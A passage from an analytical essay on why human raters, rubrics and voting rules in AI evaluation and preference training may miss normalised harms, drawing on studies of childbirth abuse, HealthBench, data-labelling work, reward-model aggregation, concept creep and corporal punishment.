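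The staff had a stronger reason than the mothers to give the approved answer, so these answers may not show that a midwife would be a better rater than a mother for a chatbot answer that recommended slapping. The research team included doctors, and it interviewed staff inside the hospital but mothers elsewhere. The paper's summary is also less favourable to the staff than its detailed results, because it states that they accepted mistreatment when women were disobedient or a baby's life was at risk, and it does not exclude slapping.

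Shimoda, Leshabari and Horiuchi (2020), in *Self-reported disrespect and abuse by nurses and midwives during childbirth in Tanzania*, asked nurses and midwives which of 22 acts they had done themselves, and had them seal their answers in envelopes for privacy. Of the 439 whose answers the researchers analysed, 96.1% reported at least one act, and the average was about five. About 21% said they had slapped a woman's legs to make her open them, 28% had scolded women who didn't comply, and 46% had cut a woman to widen the vaginal opening without her consent. Staff didn't always have a free choice. In many hospitals, for instance, they couldn't give women much privacy because there were no partitions between beds.

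Only 23% of the nurses and midwives said they had ever carried out a vaginal examination without consent. In the Dar es Salaam hospital that Sando and colleagues studied, observers recorded this for 81% of women. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain the low figure, because almost as many staff admitted to slapping. It's more likely that many of them didn't realize they had left out consent. They may also have assumed that a woman consented by lying down. Some of the gap may also exist because the two studies covered different hospitals in different years.

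The women in that hospital rarely reported these examinations either, so staff and patients may both have failed to see the problem. But the observers were also nurse-midwives, and their profession evidently didn't stop them from seeing it when their task was to watch for it.

### When physicians write the marking scheme

Professionals' blind spots can also enter the rubrics they write. The best-known medical rubrics are those in OpenAI's HealthBench, for which 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for judging AI responses in 5,000 health conversations (*Medmarks*, 2026). In 2026, OpenAI added a harder test, *HealthBench Professional*. It has 525 cases (*InclusionMed*, 2026), and at least three physicians settled the criteria for each.

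Other researchers reuse HealthBench's criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an AI model to apply 41,180 of them to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Any harm the physicians left out of the criteria would be missing from this study too.

Recruiting physicians in 60 countries should help with customs that differ from place to place, but a belief that doctors pick up from the same textbooks could survive. Research on HealthBench and similar tests has mostly measured how often professionals disagree, which is a different problem from sharing a mistaken belief. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses physicians' verdicts on whether responses met the criteria. After accounting for the physician and the criterion, 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of that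 variation could be physicians changing their minds from day to day.

Mental health specialists also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses using a shared rubric. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they had different ideas of good care, including how directive a chatbot should be.

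A more specific rubric may help. Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used a detailed one to judge how chatbots handled suicide risk, and their agreement was about 0.77. The two studies used different cases and forms, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the rubric.

Disagreement like this makes it somewhat less likely that all psychiatrists will miss the same harm, since one may object to what another accepts. It also means that a rubric written by one professional may contain that person's opinions rather than the profession's. High agreement is reassuring only if the criteria include the right harms. Clinicians could agree almost perfectly about whether a chatbot recommended a crisis line and never consider whether it demeaned the user.

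Comparing clinicians with AI judges hasn't revealed a consistent blind spot. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI judges scored chatbots almost a point lower on clinical safety than licensed clinicians did. The clinicians may have missed real dangers, or the AI judges may have been too cautious. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, with all four AI judges more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 responses. The two clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the responses, so the choice of clinician would have changed the result considerably.

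Researchers have also begun to check the rubrics themselves. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an AI judge classed 65.4% of HealthBench Professional's criteria as misaligned or too rigid, though according to the paper, such rates depend heavily on which AI model does the checking. Reviewers can find badly written criteria this way, but finding a harm that no criterion covers is much harder and requires someone who already has that harm in mind.

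Another approach is to tie each criterion to published evidence. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence, and generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists in China wrote criteria, and three other clinicians checked the evidence behind them. Physicians working on another Chinese test, *ClinConsensus* (2026), drew on local practice as well as guidelines. This makes the criteria more realistic, but if local practice accepts a harm, the criteria could accept it too.

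Checking the evidence should catch a claim like the one about thicker skin. It would have helped much less with the race coefficient before 2021, when the standard formulas still included it and its defenders could cite published measurements.

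## How much is lost through instructions, screening and voting?

One of the five physicians who rated Med-PaLM 2's claim about thicker skin reported bias. If a developer had used those ratings for training and settled each label by majority vote, the answer would have been labeled unbiased and the physician's objection lost. An objection can also be lost earlier, when the instructions don't allow for it or when a company hires only raters who agree with its own staff. There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of the total loss at any company, but researchers have studied each stage, and simple arithmetic shows the effect of voting.

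### Doing what the client expects

Companies that label data usually work from a client's instructions, which determine the categories workers can use. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on 24 interviews with workers, managers and engineers. At the Sofia company, a client wanted workers to label faces in photographs by sex, age and ethnicity. The client's email listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". Nearly all the workers were refugees or migrants from the Middle East, so the list had no obvious place for people like them. The worker who managed the project nevertheless found it easy, and said nobody had asked him about it. Many interviewees in Sofia had limited English, so they may have had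 doubts they couldn't explain.

A client's correction can change what workers believe as well as what they write down. Elisabeth (a code name), a reviewer in Buenos Aires, was certain she was reading a client's instructions correctly until the client rejected the work. "I had been wrong all along," she concluded. On another project, a client let her team create its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, and the team tried to guess which ones the client would value. When Miceli and colleagues asked what "quality" meant, people at both companies said, in different words, that it meant doing what the client expects.

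If raters of AI outputs react as Elisabeth did, one who is corrected for flagging the kitchen answer may stop thinking of it as harmful. But people may hold a moral objection more firmly than an opinion about vehicles. They may also keep their opinion but stop expressing it. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews from Venezuela and Argentina, and concludes that economic dependence makes data workers obedient to instructions. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that workers seldom have a channel for challenging the labels.

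Examples in instructions can also narrow what workers write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 collections of test questions that crowd workers wrote for language models. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one simple pattern, such as starting with "How long", as did about 61% of the questions workers wrote. For two of the collections, the researchers also looked at what workers wrote without any examples, and the pattern was much less common.

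Judging an answer differs from writing a question because the rater doesn't have to think of the harm unaided. But the result makes it more plausible that raters who are given only slurs and death threats as examples will look mainly for those. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of examples. This would help with normalised harms only if someone had already recognised one and added it to the pool.

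Some flags are mistakes and should be removed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied raters in DICES, a dataset of provocative chatbot conversations, by fitting a simple set of rules to each rater's labels and comparing it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had flagged conversations in which only the user wrote anything harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others had flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts labelled these replies safe, but the instructions didn't make clear whether they were. A developer who discarded all these flags would lose a reasonable objection along with the mistakes.

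### Flags that never reach the reward model

Even a form with the right box may not help. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents for six families of models, including OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT. InstructGPT's raters ranked several replies to the same prompt and answered questions about each reply, such as whether it gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. A rater who objected to the kitchen answer could have ticked "harmful advice".

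But OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings, and Chalkidis found no mention of any special use of the raters' other answers. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. So a rater could have ticked the box, ranked the response first because the rest of the training plan was excellent, and thereby trained the reward model to favour it.

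In 2022, Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which avoids the problem of a narrow list. But it left out the comparisons in which raters expressed the weakest preferences, so a rater's slight misgivings about the kitchen answer would have had no effect on the model.

### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate outputs for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers wanted people who were good at detecting sensitive content. They checked how often candidates' flags and preferences matched their own, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement, and scored the candidates' responses to sensitive prompts. They also asked which topics or cultural groups candidates were comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and made the final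 choice subjectively.

The question about cultural groups could bring in people who notice harms the researchers miss, but the agreement test would then mark them down for it. Suppose a test has 100 items, and the researchers have wrongly passed 20 that contain a normalised harm. A candidate who flags all 20 and agrees with the researchers on 90% of the others scores 72%, just below the cut-off. An equally careful candidate who misses the same 20 harms as the researchers scores 92%.

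If only five of the 100 items contain a normalised harm, the more perceptive candidate scores about 86%, well above the 75% cut-off. The cut-off would therefore exclude such candidates only if the test contained many normalised harms, which seems unlikely. Hiring the highest scorers would exclude more of them, since even five such items put the perceptive candidate five points behind the other. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes screening that keeps only labellers who agree closely with experts. Anthropic's 2022 project didn't filter workers by agreement and instead looked for the most prolific ones.

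These accounts are four years old, and companies have published very little since. Chalkidis found nothing more from OpenAI about how it chose raters for later models. Anthropic disclosed little beyond its use of outside platforms. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but didn't make clear whether these included collecting preference data.

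Similarly, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, lists data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers had remained opaque. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the following edition, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of that fall may come from changes to the test, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new measures and covered several companies for the first time. Even so, outsiders would have no way to tell whether a developer today was selecting raters who agree with its staff or deliberately looking for people who disagree.

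### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer can also drop raters after they have finished rating, for example because their answers look erratic. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how this would change harm labels in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. Some of the scores were clearly unreliable. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

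The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

A rater's inconsistency is the ratio of how much their scores vary within a theme to how much they vary across prompts picked at random. A ratio close to 1 means the scores vary about as much in both cases. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

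The effect looks smaller in the paper's appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority verdict, using a score of 50 as the cut-off for harm. Compared with draws from the whole group, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only consistent raters, and on 11 when they drew only inconsistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts.

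The consistent raters reported more harm, but they may have been too strict, since nobody had established independently which prompts were harmful. Removing the other raters would therefore not necessarily uncover harms that developers are missing. The measure also favours people who judge by topic. A rater who gives 80 to every prompt about drugs looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives 90 to a request for a recipe and 10 to a question about treatment looks erratic, though most people would probably trust the second rater more.

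That isn't a good argument for keeping every rater, either. When a person gives the same dangerous request both 100 and 0, the scores add noise rather than a neglected point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Filtering by consistency also doesn't remove raters who miss the same harm every time. A chef who approves of humiliation in every kitchen is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect people who consistently interpret a word like "harm" differently than the designers intended.

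### One flag among five

Suppose one rater in five can see what is wrong with the kitchen answer, and the developer draws five raters at random from a large pool. A majority vote flags the answer only if at least three of the five can see the harm:

P(at least 3 of 5) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five raters each independently have a 20% chance of flagging a harm, a majority vote catches it 5.8% of the time. An any-vote rule, where a single flag is enough, catches it 67.2% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

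Any-vote also counts every rater's mistaken flags. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, majority vote flags about 0.1% of harmless answers and any-vote flags 22.6%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 answers, of which 30 contain a harm that one rater in five can see. It also includes a compromise rule that requires two flags.

| Flags needed, out of 5 | Harmful answers caught (of 30) | Harmless answers flagged (of 970) |
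|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-vote) | 20 | 219 |
| 2 | 8 | 22 |
| 3 (majority vote) | 2 | 1 |

If one rater's vote is enough to flag an answer, someone would have to read about 240 flagged answers to find 20 real harms. That might be worth the effort if a flag only leads to a second look, but not if the model learns to refuse everything that gets flagged.

Hiring more raters makes majority vote worse in this case. Only a fifth of the pool can see the harm, so a large panel is very unlikely to have a majority who can. With 25 raters, majority vote would catch the harm about once in 2,700 tries. If nobody in the pool can see the harm, neither rule catches it, however many raters there are. Any flags would be accidental, and harmless answers would get just as many.

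The calculation assumes that raters are drawn independently. If a developer recruits each panel from a single office or country, more panels will have nobody who sees the harm, and any-vote will catch less than 67.2%.

Majority votes override whole groups in real data. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES judged some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had judged safe. Groups also disagreed with each other. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough in one conversation, raters with a college education called the reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. Training a model only on the majority's labels discards these disagreements.

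### What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Developers can avoid an explicit vote by training the reward model on every rater's comparisons. The training then combines the raters' opinions, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows mathematically how. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. The rater's identity is an obvious example. The reward model receives a prompt and two replies, but no information about the raters, such as that one of them was once a trainee in a brutal kitchen.

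One example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on its users' preferences, it will mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

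Suppose that, in the kitchen example, 80% of raters value the training plan that includes a public dressing-down one point more than the same plan without it. The other 20% value the gentler plan ten points more. Averaged over all raters, the gentler plan is better by 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But the comparisons record only that 80% of raters chose the harsher plan. Under the usual formula connecting choices to scores, the reward model will score the harsher plan about 1.4 points higher. It would learn the same scores if the 20% objected only mildly.

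Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two replies, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a method from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters see every pair equally often.

A Borda count can produce a different winner from a majority vote. In a hypothetical example, raters choose between the harsh plan, the gentle plan and a useless reply. Sixty per cent rank them in that order. The other 40% put the gentle plan first, the harsh plan second and the useless reply last. The table shows each reply's Borda count, and what happens if the 40% pretend that the harsh plan is the worst.

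| Reply | Everyone is honest | Objectors rank the harsh plan last |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh plan | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gentle plan | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Useless reply | 0 | 0.2 |

The objectors make the gentle plan win by exaggerating, even though 60% of raters still prefer the harsh one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference learning gives raters this incentive to misreport their views. If only one rater in five objected, the harsh plan would win even if those objectors exaggerated.

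Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which reply raters value most on average, even with unlimited data. A developer would need other information, such as ratings of how serious each harm is or a record of who made each choice.

As a partial remedy, they suggest training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters may have judged by different standards. They tested this on Anthropic's public preference data, in which raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard applied to which pair.

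The test used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that estimated a range of scores for each reply, and used the lowest score in the range, did so for 13%. It was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts (66% compared with 68%).

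The raters in that experiment were following different instructions, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a harm that only some raters had learned to see as normal. The method relies on disagreement between raters, so it would probably also miss a harm that they all approved.

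## When is a rater who passes an accepted practice wrong?

The calculations about voting rest on the assumption that the kitchen answer is harmful, which makes every rater who passed it mistaken. Many chefs would dispute that assumption. To call a pass a mistake, a developer has to say what standard the rater failed to meet, and Coyne argues that the standard depends on what the developer wants raters to do.

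### Three jobs a rater might have

Coyne describes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement, answering as the designers would if they had time to read everything. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have authority, somewhat as a legislature does, so that the developer should act on their verdict because of whom they represent, even if it thinks the verdict is wrong.

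Suppose a father in Singapore asks a chatbot what to do about a nine-year-old who keeps lying about homework, and the chatbot recommends a few strokes of the cane. Many Singaporeans would find this unremarkable. *Physical discipline as a normative childhood experience in Singapore* (Sudo, Won and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 survey in which 72% of adults said that caning children was sometimes or always acceptable. In 2010, 78% of adults did not consider it definitely abuse. Whether a Singaporean rater is wrong to pass the chatbot's answer depends on the rater's role.

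| Role | A question that fits it | When a pass is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Does this fit company policy? | The designers would have flagged it |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, would this harm the child? | It would harm the child |
| Evidence about community views | Would most people where you live object to this? | Most of them would |
| Authority | As a representative of your community, should a chatbot give this advice? | Never, if the panel is legitimate and its view of harm is a reasonable one |

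If raters extend the designers' judgement, whether a rater is wrong depends on what the designers think. Designers who think that caning did them no harm will want a pass, and in Coyne's account they have no reason to defer to a rater who objects. Likewise, the students who knew their college's definition of hazing and rejected it were wrong by the college's standard, but not obviously by any other. Coyne allows one exception, for designers who want raters to track harm itself rather than the designers' opinion of it. Those designers should choose raters who are good at tracking harm.

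When a developer asks raters to report their community's views, a rater who passes an accepted practice is correct, even if the practice is harmful. A Singaporean who privately thinks caning children is cruel would still have to say that most people accept it. The developer must also decide which community it means, because the same model will also advise fathers in Sweden, which banned hitting children in 1979.

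When raters have the authority to decide a question by vote, their vote can't be false, but it can lack legitimacy. Coyne thinks the raters would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by their votes. Majority rule is also easier to defend when the losers have a chance of winning other votes. A panel of adults could match Singapore's adult population and still leave out everyone who might be caned, and children would lose every time.

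The raters, their community and the designers can all be wrong only when the raters are giving evidence about a fact. Coyne thinks agreement statistics suit this role, but they can't reveal a harm that all the raters miss.

Developers can't avoid the problem by simply asking raters about "harm". OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or personal judgement. Raters who interpret it differently could give different answers and all be correct. Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into separate questions, each with its own raters and its own way of combining their answers. Raters could then say that caning harms children and also that their neighbours approve of it.

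### When the meaning of harm widens

Raters who answer a factual question still need an idea of what counts as harm, and that idea changes. The psychologist Nick Haslam named one such change "concept creep" in 2016. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne explain in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021) that ideas such as bullying, abuse and trauma have spread outwards to new kinds of case (horizontal creep) and downwards to milder ones (vertical creep). In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. It now also covers mistreatment between adults at work, shunning a colleague, and acts that happened only once or weren't intended.

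Psychologists once used the word "bullying" only when children were involved. A rater who passes the kitchen answer may be using that older definition, under which the chef isn't a bully. A critic could go further and argue that the low flag rate is correct and the raters who flag the answer have an inflated idea of harm. This view has some support from Levari's study, in which students rejected more borderline proposals once unethical ones became rare.

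Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such changes are good or bad, but they say some concepts should change and others shouldn't. A shopper who can't find yellow bananas is right to start counting speckled ones as ripe, but a radiologist who finds fewer tumours shouldn't start seeing them in healthy tissue. Harm to a trainee seems closer to the radiologist's case, because humiliation presumably hurts however common it is in other kitchens.

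The evidence for creep is also too patchy to support the critic's argument. Haslam and colleagues describe a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, which found that some harm concepts had broadened. But *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) calls the evidence mixed for vertical creep, the kind the critic mostly has in mind. When researchers diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders, they found no general loosening of the criteria, although the criteria for some conditions, such as autism, did widen.

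Haslam thinks wider concepts can trivialise serious harms, but can also bring attention to mistreatment that people used to ignore. For example, the concept of child abuse expanded to include severe neglect, and few people would want to undo that.

A developer can at least measure how much a flag rate depends on the definition. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) had three AI models label texts using competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, assassination and hate speech. Switching from one definition to another changed the labels of 2.9% to 61.0% of texts on average, depending on the concept and the model. Rewording a definition without changing its meaning made less difference in every case. Human raters may follow definitions less closely than models do, but a developer comparing flag rates between years or teams should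 first check that the definition was the same.

A fixed definition won't remove every difference between raters. According to Haslam and colleagues, people with a broad idea of bullying also tend to have broad ideas of trauma and prejudice, and they are more likely to be female, politically liberal and empathic. So a developer that hires whoever flags the most will partly be selecting for a general outlook on harm.

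### Mistaking a difference for a harm

Outsiders can also misread a practice. Sudo and colleagues describe two Chinese ideas, *chiao shun* (training) and *guan* (governing), in which strict control of a child expresses concern. A parent who doesn't exercise it may seem uncaring. An American rater might see hostility in advice to be strict and flag a harmless answer. If enough raters did the same, the model would learn to lecture Singaporean parents about ordinary parenting.

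A stronger version of this objection is that acceptance changes the harm itself. The cultural normativeness theory in psychology holds that hitting does less damage where children see it as a normal part of being looked after. If that is true, the Singaporean rater may know something about caning that the American doesn't. *Harsh Physical Discipline and Externalizing Behaviors in Children* describes a study that linked physical discipline to aggression at school among European American children but not among African American children. Sudo and colleagues judge the research inconclusive overall. A few studies found that acceptance reduces the damage without removing it, and a few others found that it makes no difference.

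A much larger analysis counts against the theory. NYU Steinhardt's *Spanking and other physical discipline lead to exclusively negative outcomes* reports that Jorge Cuartas and colleagues combined 195 studies from 92 low- and middle-income countries. Physical punishment was associated with worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes, including mental health, schoolwork and children's relationships with their parents. It had no clear link with the other three, and the researchers found no benefits. These correlations don't prove that physical punishment caused the problems, but they make it hard to argue that children who are hit are worse off only in rich countries.

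Sudo and colleagues also asked Singaporean nine-year-olds about their parents. The more often fathers used physical discipline, the less caring their children said they were, though there was no such link for mothers. Fathers who hit more may also be colder in other ways, but their children, who are Singaporean too, didn't credit the hitting as a form of care. An outsider who flags the caning answer is disagreeing with many of the adults in a culture, but not with everyone in it.

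### When people say they don't mind

Asking the people on the receiving end may not settle the matter. Amartya Sen, the economist who compared reports of illness in Kerala and Bihar, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both warned that deprived people adjust to what they can get. For example, a woman whose family has never let her work may say that she doesn't want a job. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as a widely voiced reason for not equating people's wellbeing with their happiness. On this view, the mothers in Guinea who found slapping acceptable had adjusted to bad hospitals, and their answers are weak evidence of whether slapping is harmful.

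Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on the same problem, thinks this line of argument dismisses people too easily. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes two of her objections. She argues that saying such people lack autonomy blames their attitudes for a choice that deprivation forced on them. She also rejects the idea, which she attributes to Sen and Nussbaum among others, that people in this position generally don't want what is good for them or don't feel entitled to it.

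The Guinean mothers fit her account rather well. A woman can want respectful care as much as anyone and still put up with a slap she thinks will save her baby. Her answer may be a sensible judgement about bad options, and a rating form that offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can't record that.

Khader thinks outsiders can treat a stated preference as suspect if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and might be given up if the person thought it over in better conditions. A developer could use part of this test by asking raters what they are comparing the practice with. For example, asking "Would slapping still be acceptable if the midwife had another way to help?" would separate the mothers who approve of slapping from those who see no alternative.

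The theory fits some raters much better than others. A head chef who approves of shouting at trainees is approving of an arrangement that suits him. He hasn't adjusted to deprivation, so there is less reason to treat his approval as a hard choice.

### Checking a pass without taking one group's word

Insiders, outsiders and the people affected can all be wrong, so a developer needs evidence that doesn't rest only on trusting one of them. It could look for practices that a profession has itself abandoned, as American kidney specialists abandoned the race coefficient. A kidney doctor can hardly dismiss that judgment as an outsider's. The developer could then write answers that recommend a range of these practices and see which raters pass them.

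But professions can also reverse themselves in the wrong direction. In the 1990s, many American doctors came to believe that an exaggerated fear of addiction had led them to undertreat pain. They prescribed opioids much more freely, and cut back only after years of rising overdose deaths. A developer who had run this test in 2000 would have marked down the cautious doctors as out of date. Some practices, like caning at home, don't belong to any profession. Legislators can reject them, but End Corporal Punishment, a campaigning organisation, says that the law fully protects only 15% of the world's children from corporal punishment. Even in countries with bans, many people still believe that hitting children is necessary, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026).

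Measurable injury is a better test when the injury is easy to trace to its cause. A rater doesn't need to consider culture to see the harm in a chatbot recommending ten times the safe dose of a drug. It is harder to show what harm hitting children causes. The WHO sheet states without qualification that corporal punishment harms children and has no positive outcomes. The psychologist Robert Larzelere and his colleagues accept that spanking is correlated with worse outcomes, but argue that badly behaved children may simply get hit more. PsyPost's *Does spanking harm child development?* reports that they compare this to hospital treatment, since people who have been in hospital also have worse health than people who haven't. After accounting for how children behaved beforehand, they concluded that spanking does harm only when parents use it too often, too severely or out of meanness.

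Randomised trials could in principle settle whether physical punishment harms children, but there are only four, all published between 1981 and 1990. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers find major flaws in the historical clinical trials*, describes a new analysis of them by Leslie Atkinson and colleagues. The trials involved 68 mothers and their children in total, and spanking was no better than the alternatives at making children stay in a time-out chair. Because the trials measured obedience, they provide almost no evidence about whether spanking causes lasting harm, and ethical rules make further trials very unlikely. Atkinson considers physical punishment a high-risk strategy but says researchers have not determined whether it causes the problems associated with it.

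A test based on injury also detects only the harms that researchers chose to measure. Cuartas and colleagues examined 19 outcomes, and a child could feel wronged without any of them being affected. The WHO sheet describes corporal punishment as a violation of a child's dignity, and it could be one even if the child grew up healthy and did well at school.

Another test is whether people change their minds once they know more or have left the place where they learned the norm. Hitting children is a good case because everyone grows up. Sudo and colleagues cite a study of young adults in Israel in which those whose parents had hit them remembered the parenting they received as meaner and less loving than the others remembered theirs. But according to the WHO sheet, parents who were hit as children are more likely to hit their own. Many people evidently keep the norm after they grow up, or take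 it up again when they have children.

A rater's change of mind may not be a correction. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that people could reverse their view of which treatment was more ethical when researchers asked the question differently. Laboratory studies also suggest that people judge a wrongdoing less severely after reading about it repeatedly, perhaps because they become less angry about it (Pillai, 2023). A cook who leaves a brutal kitchen might likewise become stricter because they no longer see the brutality every day, without learning anything new. Cooks who hated the kitchen are also more likely to leave.

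Giving raters information is a cleaner test than waiting for them to leave their institution. A researcher could tell half the raters one relevant fact, such as what Singaporean children said about their fathers, and see whether they start flagging the caning answer. Sometimes the information would favour the insiders. Residents who learned why police officers want to see a driver's hands might stop finding the order to show them rude.

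The most demanding test is to have both sides argue and see which reasons hold up. On caning, the two sides agree on more than one might expect. Larzelere's side agrees that frequent or severe hitting is harmful. Singaporean adults who accepted caning often set conditions, for instance that it be infrequent and leave no permanent marks, and almost everyone in the surveys considered burning a child to be abuse. So a rater who passes advice to cane a child hard enough to leave scars is wrong by both sides' standards. A rater who passes the few strokes that the chatbot recommended to the father is probably wrong on the factual question, given the evidence. The two sides still disagree about a single light smack.

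Argument may not settle that dispute. In *More Arguments for the Weakness of the Empirical Evidence*, Gunnoe, Larzelere and colleagues (2025) respond to 13 concerns about an earlier commentary of theirs, but they are no closer to their critics on whether the evidence justifies banning spanking. Debates also favour people who are confident and good at arguing. The nine-year-old and the kitchen trainee are unlikely to take part, and if they did, they might not contradict somebody with power over them.

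None of these tests can reliably find a harm that nobody has recognised. Before Carmita Wood's group named sexual harassment, no profession had disowned it and no researcher was counting the injuries. A panel debating office manners might not have thought to bring it up. The only sign would have been that women like Wood were miserable and left their jobs for reasons they couldn't explain. An employer who asked why might have learned something, but people leave jobs for many reasons, most of them unrelated to an undiscovered harm.

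## Does a more varied pool of raters catch more?

Many normalised harms are already obvious to somebody, such as a former trainee who reads the kitchen answer, so the usual proposal is to add more of those people to the pool. Researchers have tried recruiting a broad demographic mix, giving each item to people with experience of the harm, and training a model to predict what the affected group would say.

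### A balanced pool of 637 people

The most careful attempt at a broad mix of raters is the DIVE dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain to fill 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Wang and colleagues seem to have analysed the same raters' scores for "harm to me" and "harm to others".

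The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images alongside the prompts that produced them. The images came from a public challenge to get harmful pictures out of innocent-looking prompts, such as "a group of typical scientists". Bias was the main concern in 450 of them, and the rest were sexually explicit or violent. Each image received about 32 ratings.

Developers usually pay for only three to five ratings per item, so the researchers simulated small panels:

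1. They picked one group, such as South Asian raters, and put everyone else in a second pool.
2. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from each pool and averaged them.
3. They noted the images that the chosen group's average marked as unsafe and the other pool's average marked as safe.
4. They repeated the draw 100 times and kept the images that came up at least half the time.

Panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that panels of all other raters passed. That is 5% to 6% of the bias images, or just under 3% of all 1,000 images. White raters missed 17 bias images that the other raters flagged.

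Each of these panels was drawn from a single group. The simulation selected images that most other raters considered safe, so a panel with one South Asian member and four others would probably have passed many of them. The result gives developers a reason to collect enough ratings from each group to look at them separately. It is much weaker evidence that adding a few people from each group to an ordinary panel would help.

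The counts are also less reliable than 100 repetitions might suggest. Each image had about 32 ratings spread across five ethnic groups, so each group supplied only about six people per image. Repeatedly drawing five of those six gives almost the same panel each time, so a few unusually strict people could put an image on the list.

Strictness may explain some of the extra flags too. Women flagged most of what men flagged, plus 9 to 14 images of each type that men passed. South Asian raters flagged extra violent and explicit images as well as biased ones. The paper doesn't report this wider pattern for Latinx raters, so their extra flags look more specific to bias.

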